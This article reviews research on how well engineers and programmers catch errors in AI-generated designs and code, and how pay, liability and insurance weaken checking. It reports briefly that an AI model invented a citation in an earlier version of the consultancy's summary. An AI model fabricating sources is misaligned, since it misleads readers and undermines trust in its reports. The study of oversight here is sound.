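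The article summarises a 2023 review of nine experiments outside healthcare, in which McMullan and colleagues found no evidence that two people detect more errors than one. In three studies of chemical manufacturing, pairs cross-checked the automation less and missed more of its failures than people working alone. Most participants in the nine studies were students, and the samples were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

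Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched hospital nurses at work giving medicines to children. When the rules required a double check, the nurses did one more than 90% of the time, but the second check was independent in only about 1% of cases. These compulsory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, there was a small but significant reduction in errors.

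The consultancy Human Reliability used an AI model to help summarise this research, and an earlier version of its article cited a paper that the model had invented. The consultancy removed the citation after a reader couldn't find the paper. The studies by McMullan and Westbrook are in established journals, but the invented citation is a reason to treat the summary's details with some caution.

The results show how easily people can end up signing off on a required second check without really checking. Neither set shows that a second check of a design is useless, because a bridge checker who carries out a separate analysis is doing something very different from two nurses looking at the same label.

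There is less evidence from design offices. *Practical examples of successful design review* (Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) calls review the most effective way to remove human error from a design, and supports this with cases in which it worked. Successful cases can show what reviewers can catch, but not how often they miss something. Investigations of failures such as Hartford and Sleipner A have the opposite bias, because they leave out designs whose errors a checker corrected in time.

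For STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014), researchers interviewed 35 structural engineers from nine firms, with experience ranging from less than a year to 55 years. Interviews like these can collect useful methods, but they can't measure how many errors the methods find. In software, advocates of formal inspection have claimed that it finds 50% to 90% of defects, a range too wide to give a structural engineer much guidance.

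Research on human error in structural engineering was most active in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*. Ren simulated the design and construction of a concrete floor slab. Four decades after Stewart and Melchers began their surveys, the simulation still used an assumed detection rate of 80%. Ren also assumed a 90% chance that someone then corrects a detected error, so each check removes 72% of errors. With these checks after every small task, the share of simulated slabs without errors rose from 51% to 83%.

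## Whether reviewers check machine output less carefully

The engineers in the 1980s surveys were checking calculations by other people. The ideal test of whether reviewers check a machine's work less carefully would give them the same design, with the same errors, and change only who they think produced it. Very few experiments do this. Most measure how often people accept right and wrong output from a machine, which shows how well they review it, but not whether they would have reviewed a colleague's work better.

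### Choosing between jet-engine brackets

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, showed 90 people pairs of brackets that support a jet engine during handling, and asked which of each pair was better. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, but most were students and only five said they were working professionals. They could rotate each bracket, see how it deformed under load and compare the two on a graph. They also saw which bracket an "optimization model" supposedly recommended. The researchers had set these recommendations beforehand, and told participants that the model might not always be right.

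The brackets came from 381 entries to a General Electric design competition. One group of 33 people judged them on mass and how far they bent, and another group of 57 also considered print time. To rank the brackets, Nandy and colleagues picked out every design that could not be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another, set those aside as the best batch, and repeated the process with the rest. Each participant saw 30 pairs. In 21 pairs, one bracket was clearly better by this ranking, and the adviser recommended it in 15 of those (71%). In the other nine, both brackets came from the same batch, so the adviser's choice was arbitrary.

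On the clear pairs, the median participant followed the advice 57% of the time with two criteria and 62% with three. Someone who followed all the right advice and none of the wrong advice would have followed it 71% of the time. With two criteria, the median participant caught 83% of the wrong recommendations but also rejected 27% of the right ones, so under-reliance was common. These participants still had a median score of about 76%, slightly better than the 71% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

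Some of the rejections were disagreements about engineering. The ranking weighted every criterion equally, but some participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. The experiment counted it as a mistake when an engineer rejected a lighter, weaker bracket for that reason, which seems harsh.

People behaved differently on the near-ties, where those with two criteria chose the recommended bracket 78% of the time, even though the recommendation was no more reliable than a coin toss. Those with three criteria chose it about 45% of the time. Participants' comments may explain the gap, since those with three criteria often worked through them in order of priority, while those with two used the recommendation to settle hard cases. The third criterion may not fully explain the difference, because the two groups also saw different pairs and took part more than two years apart,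 in 2021 and 2023. Still, it makes sense that a machine would influence engineers most when they have no firm view.

Earlier design studies summarised by Nandy and colleagues also had mixed results. In a 2022 study of drone design, people produced better designs with AI help than without it. In a 2021 study of truss design, AI help seemed to make the strongest teams perform worse. A 2022 chess study found that people who lost confidence in themselves could start to rely on bad AI advice, but in a similar study with an engineering task, less confident people were less likely to accept the AI's suggestions.

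The bracket experiment is an easy test of reviewing because participants always had an alternative on the screen, with the numbers for both brackets side by side. An engineer who receives one finished design has to work out what a better one would look like.

### Accepting a number that is already there

People find fewer errors when the machine's answer is already filled in and the evidence against it takes some work to find. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures but presented them as extracted by an AI. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

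Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, and missed more of the real errors, than people who only had to click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Rejecting a design usually takes effort too, because the reviewer has to write a comment and often propose a fix. A firm more worried about missed errors than false alarms would do well to let reviewers flag a doubt without having to resolve it.

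A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even though the sceptics rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures contained errors, which favoured the sceptics. Where nearly every figure is right, the same sceptics could easily be less accurate than people who accept more figures.

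Participants caught 82% of errors in which the digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that they could recognise only by understanding the rules about which emissions count. Two tables had much lower scores than the rest, so the 31% figure may partly reflect one confusing table. Still, the result is consistent with the file store beam example, where the office load is a correct value for a different room.

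Longer checks don't necessarily help people who lack the knowledge to judge the answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

In one experiment, 192 people first gave their own answer, then questioned the model for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting everything the model told them. In the other, 106 freelancers saw the model's answer and its reasoning, then researched online for around 20 minutes per question. They scored 73% or 74%, depending on the group. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the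 wrong ones.

These results are reason for caution about the proposal that engineers should make their own estimate before seeing the machine's. Participants in both experiments did this, but most then moved towards the model's answer. Their first answers were little better than guesses, so they had no good reason to stick to them. An engineer who has worked out 216 kilonewton-metres from the brief has much better reason to keep that answer. North Carolina's requirement that engineers be capable of reproducing an AI's output would rule out most of Recchia and colleagues' participants as reviewers, and this evidence supports excluding them.

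### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers have more experience reviewing AI output than most engineers do, and several experiments from 2026 measured how well they do it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on *assertions*, which are short statements of what must be true of a program's result. For example, an assertion for a beam calculation might be that the moment is never negative. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

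The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49% of the wrong ones. In design review terms, that is a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%. The false alarm rate is almost the same as in the two-criteria bracket experiment, but the detection rate is far lower. The programmers were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the task, they often compared each part of the assertion with the function's written description. A programmer who checks this way can miss a wrong assertion whose parts all sound like the description.

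The result matters for the view that tests and software should do most of the checking, because people would still have to judge whether the tests are right. An assertion is much shorter than the program it tests, so the reviewer has less to read, but these programmers still missed half of the errors in single assertions about simple functions. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would probably write better ones, which would leave fewer errors to find but wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

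In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between receiving an agent's work and approving it. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks participants had to run before handing it over in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error those checks did not cover, in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks tested only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

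Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), although in 65 cases they did at least one thing beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its own code. They examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't see what the evidence meant.

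One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it. The participant had to think of refunds as a possible source of error, much as a reviewer of the file store has to ask whether the load suits the room.

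More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

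### The same code with a different label

None of these experiments had a comparison group reviewing a person's work. Programmers might also have missed half of the wrong assertions if a colleague had written them. Savoie and Frey's engineers thought of their simulation as a colleague's, and they mostly missed the mistake in it when they followed the statistical plan.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came closer to the ideal test. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four files of Python code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Humans had written all the code, and the researchers had planted faults in it. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some reviewers and not for others.

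Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers spent more time looking at code when it was labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% more for complex passages. Their eyes moved in jumps of similar length either way, which suggests that they read equally closely. This is evidence against the idea that people check work less carefully when told a machine did it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the label came with highlighting and a prompt to read, either of which could hold a reviewer's attention. People working to a deadline may also behave differently from people in front of an eye tracker. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure how many of the planted faults reviewers found.

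They also cite earlier work by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a program change came from a machine. Reviewers who do this could spend just as long on a machine's work and still miss more of the errors that the tests don't cover.

### Whether explanations help

A common proposal is to have the machine explain its answer so that reviewers can judge its reasoning. The results so far are disappointing. Nandy and colleagues gave about half of the people in their three-criteria experiment an example of a similar bracket that the adviser would also have recommended. The examples had no measurable effect on whether people followed the advice or how accurate they were. When asked whether the examples had helped them understand the recommendations, 15 people said yes and 14 said no.

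Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to some of the assertions, but these didn't help overall either. Inaccurate comments cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% compared with accurate ones. They also made programmers more confident than they were with no comment. This is a concern because an AI system that misunderstands a task may well misdescribe its solution too.

Recchia and colleagues had the model suggest questions that the freelancers could research to test its answer. Experts thought that at least some of these questions would lead people towards the truth when the model was wrong, but the freelancers who received them did no better than the others. Showing participants the model's arguments for both possible answers was more promising. In the experiment with conversations, participants who first read these arguments were more accurate than the others when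 the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

If this result holds up, it suggests that reviewers benefit more from arguments against the machine's answer than from arguments for it. That would be a reason to prefer the defeaters that Jovchevski and colleagues propose to explanations of why the machine is right.

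### Experts doing their own work

Many of these participants were students or online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks, and licensed engineers might reasonably object that they would take more care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for this. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts, but on tasks outside their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

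The argument is plausible but rests on a handful of studies. The list of nine includes one study twice, and Ziadeh and Knoche divide it into groups that add up to ten. The studies also differ in other ways. Many of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a case in front of them, so task difficulty could explain part of the difference. Another difference is that the pilots in the cockpit experiments were doing their own job.

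Newer results are fairly reassuring about how often trained people give up a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so on these counts the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 abandoned judgements are about 7% of all assessments, but this figure understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because many of the 560 assessments offered no wrong advice to follow.

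*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice, and the cadets were not noticeably better at avoiding that mistake.

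In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Most design reviewers don't, because they receive a finished design. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI system if they see its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis. So these low rates may reflect the order of the work as much as the participants' expertise, and a firm that gives its engineers completed drawings may not see rates as low.

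### What engineers say about checking

Surveys tend to be more reassuring than experiments. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 software practitioners whether they would be comfortable using AI-generated code in a live product without human review. Most said no, and some others would accept it only for non-critical tasks. Yet about half said they often turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often relied on it instead of involving co-workers.

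The practitioners could be telling the truth about reviewing AI output and still miss most of the errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran extra checks on the agent's code in 65 of 71 cases, but they fixed fewer than half of the defects. A survey answer that people review AI output is therefore little evidence of whether the review works.

Confidence is no better as a guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. A manager may therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are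 you sure it's right?"

### Twenty errors either way

Even if people review machine output less well, the finished designs could be better, because the machine may make fewer errors. The number of faulty designs that get through is the number of designs, times the share that contain an error, times the share of those that reviewers miss.

Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 designs drafted by people, and 10% contain one serious error. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors find 80 of the 100 and miss 20. If a machine drafts the designs instead and only 3% contain such an error, reviewers who still catch 80% find 24 of the 30 and miss 6. But if they catch only a third, they find 10 and miss 20, so the designs are no safer than before.

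| Who drafted the 1,000 designs | Designs with an error | Detection rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Machine | 30 | 80% | 6 |
| Machine | 30 | 49% | 15 |
| Machine | 30 | 39% | 18 |
| Machine | 30 | 33% | 20 |
| Machine | 30 | No review | 30 |

The 49% and 39% are the rates from the assertion and silent-defect experiments. If they applied to engineering designs, which nobody has shown, fewer errors would still get through with the machine, but its advantage would be much smaller than its error rate suggests. If the machine's error rate fell below 2%, the outcome would no longer depend on review, because fewer than 20 errors would get through even if nobody looked at the designs.

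The 10% and 3% are made up, and the real figures could favour either side. Geng and colleagues' agents, which used small models, failed in 10% of runs on building frames. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic defect finders on large collections of code. Python code written by people had more defects than code from two of the AI models tested and fewer than code from a third model. Many of those defects were matters of style or structure that would never make a program fail. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, but a machine that makes fewer errors could still make worse ones.

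### Why rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss things they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that after many images without a tool, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

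Part of this is a reasonable response to false alarms. A reviewer with the rates from the assertion experiment flags 49% of faulty items and 26% of correct ones. Among the 1,000 designs by people, that reviewer would flag about 49 faulty designs and 234 good ones, so roughly one objection in six would be justified. Among the machine's designs, the reviewer would flag about 15 faulty designs and 252 good ones, so only about one objection in 18 would be justified. Reviewers who find that so few of their objections are justified will probably start to object less.

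Some of the misses in laboratory searches for rare targets are hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the effect of rarity disappeared when people could take back their last answer, as a design reviewer can. But the effect also appears in careful professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test cases to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

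The study of coding agents hints at something similar. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. If one success is enough to undo the effect of a failure, an engineer who sees an error every few months has little chance of staying alert. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Beck and colleagues found no such pattern. People checked the last seven figures equally well whether the first three were all right or all wrong, perhaps because nothing as obvious as a failed test drew attention to the early errors.

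The rarity of errors alone probably wouldn't eliminate the machine's advantage. When people searched for tools, they missed nearly twice the share of targets when one in a hundred was a target as when one in ten was. If going from 10% to 3% had the same effect on design reviewers, they would miss about 38% of errors instead of 20%. Then 11 of the machine's 30 errors would get through, which is more than the 6 expected at a 20% miss rate but still fewer than the 20 from human designs.

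The detection rate could fall much further if the machine's errors are also harder to see. There is good reason to expect that, because an agent that revises a design until every automatic check passes removes the errors that are easiest to find. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If 83 of the 100 errors in the human drafts are easy and 17 hard, reviewers catch about 80 in all. If all 30 of the machine's errors are hard, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, catch 9 and miss 21. Telling them to pay more attention would be unfair and probably wouldn't help much, because the errors would be just as hard to see.

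## How pay, time and liability affect checking

Reviewers need more time to find hard errors, and who pays for that time depends on the contract. Engineering firms usually charge by the hour or agree a fixed fee in advance. On an hourly contract, the client pays for the review, so the firm loses nothing by checking carefully unless the client has capped the bill. On a fixed fee, every extra hour of checking reduces the firm's profit.

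Many firms also give engineers a *utilisation target*, the share of their working time they must charge to projects. With a target of 85%, an engineer who works 40 hours a week must charge 34. If the engineer spends another eight hours checking the design after a project's review budget has run out, either the engineer misses the target or the project goes over budget. The extra checking looks like poor performance, while an error missed in a quick check may not be found for years.

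AI gives firms more incentive to save money by cutting review. If a design takes 100 hours to draft and 20 to review, a firm that halves the review saves 10 hours out of 120, or about 8%. If AI cuts the drafting to 10 hours, halving the review saves 10 hours out of 30, and the firm can undercut a careful competitor by a third. The client probably won't notice the shorter review, because both firms' designs look finished when they arrive.

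### What firms and their clients say

The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an American trade association for engineering firms, interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They included firm leaders, public owners of infrastructure, software vendors, AI consultants, insurance and legal specialists, and licensing officials. The institute notes that many firms have historically earned their revenue largely by billing for their time, and that AI undermines this model by reducing the hours their work takes.

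Public owners said that they buy expertise, not hours. One told the institute, "I care whether the answer is right." A firm might therefore be able to sell a thorough check as part of the product. Lucas (2026), in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, similarly argues to architects and engineers that firms gain a competitive edge if they build their governance around the professional seal and explain it to clients. But clients can pay extra for careful review only if they can tell it from careless review, and the seal looks the same whether the review was careful or not.

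The firm leaders had not settled how to measure productivity and judge employees once tasks take fewer hours. If they count drawings issued instead of hours, reviewers will be under more pressure.

The 21 people interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute largely agreed that an engineer's judgement is the main safeguard of quality. The institute advises firms to have a person review AI-generated work before it influences a project, to update their quality procedures, and to keep schedule pressure from compromising engineering judgement. It also warns that financial pressure may lead firms to put efficiency ahead of oversight. But its recommendations on technical reliability and liability don't include budgeting hours for review or giving credit for finding errors. Its chapter on the workforce does suggest rewarding continuous learning. The institute chose the interviewees for their range of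 experience, so the interviews can't show how many firms already set aside time for review or how much they spend on it.

### How a better machine weakens the reason to check

Often one person pays for a check and another benefits from it. Suppose a self-employed reviewer could spend ten extra hours on each design, at a cost of $2,000, and raise the detection rate by 50 percentage points. A missed error costs $500,000, but people trace it back to the reviewer only one time in five, in which case the reviewer pays the full amount.

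If 5% of designs contain such an error, the extra hours save an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $12,500 per design. The reviewer's share is a fifth of that, or $2,500, which is more than the $2,000 cost. If a better machine brings the error rate down to 2%, the average total saving falls to $5,000, so the check is still well worth doing. But the reviewer's share falls to $1,000, which is less than the check costs, so the reviewer loses money by doing it.

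| Designs with a serious error | Cost of the extra check | Saving to everyone | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 4% | $2,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.8% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $400 |

In this invented example, a reviewer has a financial reason to check until the error rate falls to 4%, but the public benefits from checking until it falls to 0.8%. Between those rates, a reviewer who thinks only about money will skip checks that everyone else should want. Some gap will exist whenever the reviewer bears only part of the cost of a missed error. Better records of who checked what would narrow it. If two in five missed errors were traced to the reviewer, the reviewer would have a financial reason to keep checking until the error rate fell to 2%.

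The calculation also assumes that ten extra hours raise detection by the same amount however good the machine is. If a better machine's remaining errors are harder to see and the extra hours raise detection by only 25 points, both thresholds double, to 8% and 1.6%.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a reviewer should check. In his model, a reviewer looking for a defect is equally likely to find it in any minute of searching, and takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is therefore 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and missing it takes up c minutes of somebody's time later. To keep the total time as low as possible, the reviewer should check until the probability of letting a defect through has fallen to κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it takes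 up 600, so the reviewer should stop when that probability reaches 5/590, or about 0.85%.

A better machine therefore makes the work faster but, at first, no safer. Whether the machine gets 10% of drafts wrong or 2%, this reviewer leaves errors in 0.85% of all drafts, and reaches that rate sooner with the better machine. Fewer errors get through only once the machine's own error rate falls below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking altogether.

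Lijo points out that someone else often bears the consequences of a missed defect. If the reviewer expects to bear only a fifth of the 600 minutes, the stopping point rises to 5/110, or about 4.5%. For a machine that gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer would check for about 4 minutes instead of 12 and let through more than five times as many defects.

Trusting the machine too much has a similar effect. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the machine errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task, as long as the true error rate is above 8.5%, but the total rises by 33.5 minutes after counting the time people later spend on the extra defects. A manager who looks only at timesheets would prefer this reviewer to a careful one. Lijo saw the same pattern in a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing figures from company filings. After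 he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it supports the model's logic more than any claim about engineers.

A firm also can't stop checking just because a machine seems reliable. Lijo calculates that a firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. For the 0.8% threshold in the table, it would need to check about 373. Few firms produce that many similar bridges, though some might produce that many steel connections.

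### Paying people to check

If people skip checks because checking doesn't pay, the obvious remedy is to pay them for it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model of the decision to accept an AI system's answer or work out one's own. A person who cares only about the payoff should accept the answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI system and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for being right and β is the penalty for being wrong. Say that an engineer is right 94% of the time and the software 85%. If independent work takes $200 worth of time and the difference between being right and wrong is worth $2,000 to the engineer, λ/(γ + β) is 10 percentage points. The engineer should accept the software's answer, since 85 is more than 84, despite being the better judge.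 So over-reliance can come from a sensible response to the payoffs, without any mistaken belief about the machine.

Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus on 180 online workers in the United States, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and was available only on images where the AI system had low confidence.

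Both bonuses reduced the share of images on which people simply accepted the AI system's answer, from 51% to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy changed little, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Holstein and colleagues report very low p-values for them, which seem to come from the way they weighted the participants.

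The targeted bonus had a larger effect on images that people tend to classify better than the AI system does, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. But people found the task more demanding and completed about 24 images instead of 25.

Many people earned the flat bonus without any independent judgement, by choosing to solve the image themselves and then giving the answer the AI system had already shown them. The rate was 45% with the flat bonus, compared with 17% without a bonus. A firm that paid engineers for each "independent calculation" could get the same result. For the file store beam, a reviewer could copy the software's 144 kilonewton-metres, add a line of working and claim the money. Paying for each error found instead rewards reviewers for raising trivial objections.

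The targeted bonus depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. That might work for a blurred photograph, but when software designs a beam using an office load taken from its own model, nothing would lead it to report low confidence in the beam, even if that load is wrong.

Other experiments have found little benefit from bonuses. Beck and colleagues offered a performance bonus to some of the workers checking emissions figures, but it had no consistent effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters with AI assistance did slightly worse with the bonus, but that difference could also be chance. The bonus did not significantly reduce over-reliance on the AI.

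These were small payments to people with no career at stake, so they don't show that money has no effect on engineers. More likely, payment helps only when extra effort would reveal the error. Someone who doesn't know which emissions count can't find out by trying harder. For an engineer who knows how to check a floor load but lacks the time, paying for the hours may do more good than a bonus for the result.

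### What people have to answer for

Accountability has produced better results than bonuses in experiments, but mainly with students. In a 2000 study, Skitka and her co-workers told some students that they would have to justify their performance on a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who didn't have to answer for anything. Making students answer for other things, such as response time, did not have this benefit.

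Engineers are also accountable for speed. A project manager who regularly asks whether the drawings went out on time, but never what the reviewer found, holds the reviewer accountable for meeting deadlines rather than for checking well. The experiment suggests that this is unlikely to reduce errors, even if the reviewer takes the deadline very seriously.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another student experiment, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with help from an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

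Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

The students may have responded differently from the pilots because they had little at stake until the researchers held them accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying, so another instruction adds little. Licensed engineers are more like the pilots, since they already have responsible charge and can lose their licences. If this explanation is right, adding another signature box to the drawing won't make them check much more carefully. However, this is only one study of pilots, and a flight simulator can't reproduce the consequences of a real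 crash.

### Negligence, discipline and insurance

Courts judge professional negligence by the *standard of care*, what a reasonably competent engineer would have done in the same circumstances. An engineer who misses an error is not necessarily negligent, because a competent engineer might have missed it too. An engineer who approves a floor without looking up what the room is for would find the review harder to defend.

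The legal and insurance specialists whom the ACEC Research Institute interviewed said that liability arises when an engineer relies on AI's mistakes without reviewing them properly, not from the mistakes themselves. Several people advised firms to record how they reviewed AI output and which assumptions they accepted or rejected, though not every exchange with the software. Such records would make it easier to trace an error to a careless reviewer and to defend a careful one. The institute adds that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI system to help with a review. The standard of care could therefore come to require automated checks as well as human ones.

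Licensing boards can discipline engineers whether or not anyone sues. The best-known American case followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The fabricator's drawings instead hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating whether the connections could carry that load. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

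The case leaves little doubt that a board can hold the engineer who sealed a design responsible for a detail that somebody else changed. The case is weaker as a deterrent, because the board acted only after a disaster. An engineer who skims a routine set of drawings will probably never face a hearing, even if the drawings contain an error.

Insurance further reduces what a mistake costs the reviewer. If the self-employed reviewer in the example has a policy that covers everything above the first $50,000 of a claim, the extra check saves the reviewer 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $250 at a 5% error rate, down from $2,500 without insurance and far less than the $2,000 the check costs. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging careless firms more, but only if they can tell which firms are careless. According to the summary of Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design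 Reliance*, legal experts say that architects' use of AI is changing how professional indemnity insurers judge risk.

Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a visitor tripping over a cable in the office. Engineers normally insure against design errors under a separate professional liability policy, which the Verisk exclusions don't change. But professional liability insurers can write their own exclusions, so a firm has to read its policy to know whether it is covered. An exclusion would give the firm a much stronger reason to check designs, since it would have to bear any loss itself. It could also leave the victims of a collapse with a claim against a firm that can't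 pay.

### A cut-price review in Florida

On March 15, 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing a worker and five people in vehicles. The case did not involve AI, but it is an unusually well-documented example of what can happen when a designer pays for the review of its own design.

The bridge was a concrete truss, and it failed at a *node*, where two members met the deck. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, gives the probable cause as errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculating the node's load and strength. It lists as a contributing cause an inadequate peer review by another firm, Louis Berger, which did not detect those errors. According to the trade magazine ENR, the load on the node was nearly twice what FIGG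 had calculated, so the discrepancy would have been easy to see for anyone who analysed the node.

FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices review its bridge design, but Florida's transport department required an outside firm. In August 2016 FIGG negotiated Louis Berger's bid down from $110,000 to $61,000, a 45% reduction, while telling the firm that the scope of work was unchanged. Louis Berger also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements. Its review left out the nodes and did not consider the stages of construction, during which the forces in a bridge can differ from those in the finished structure.

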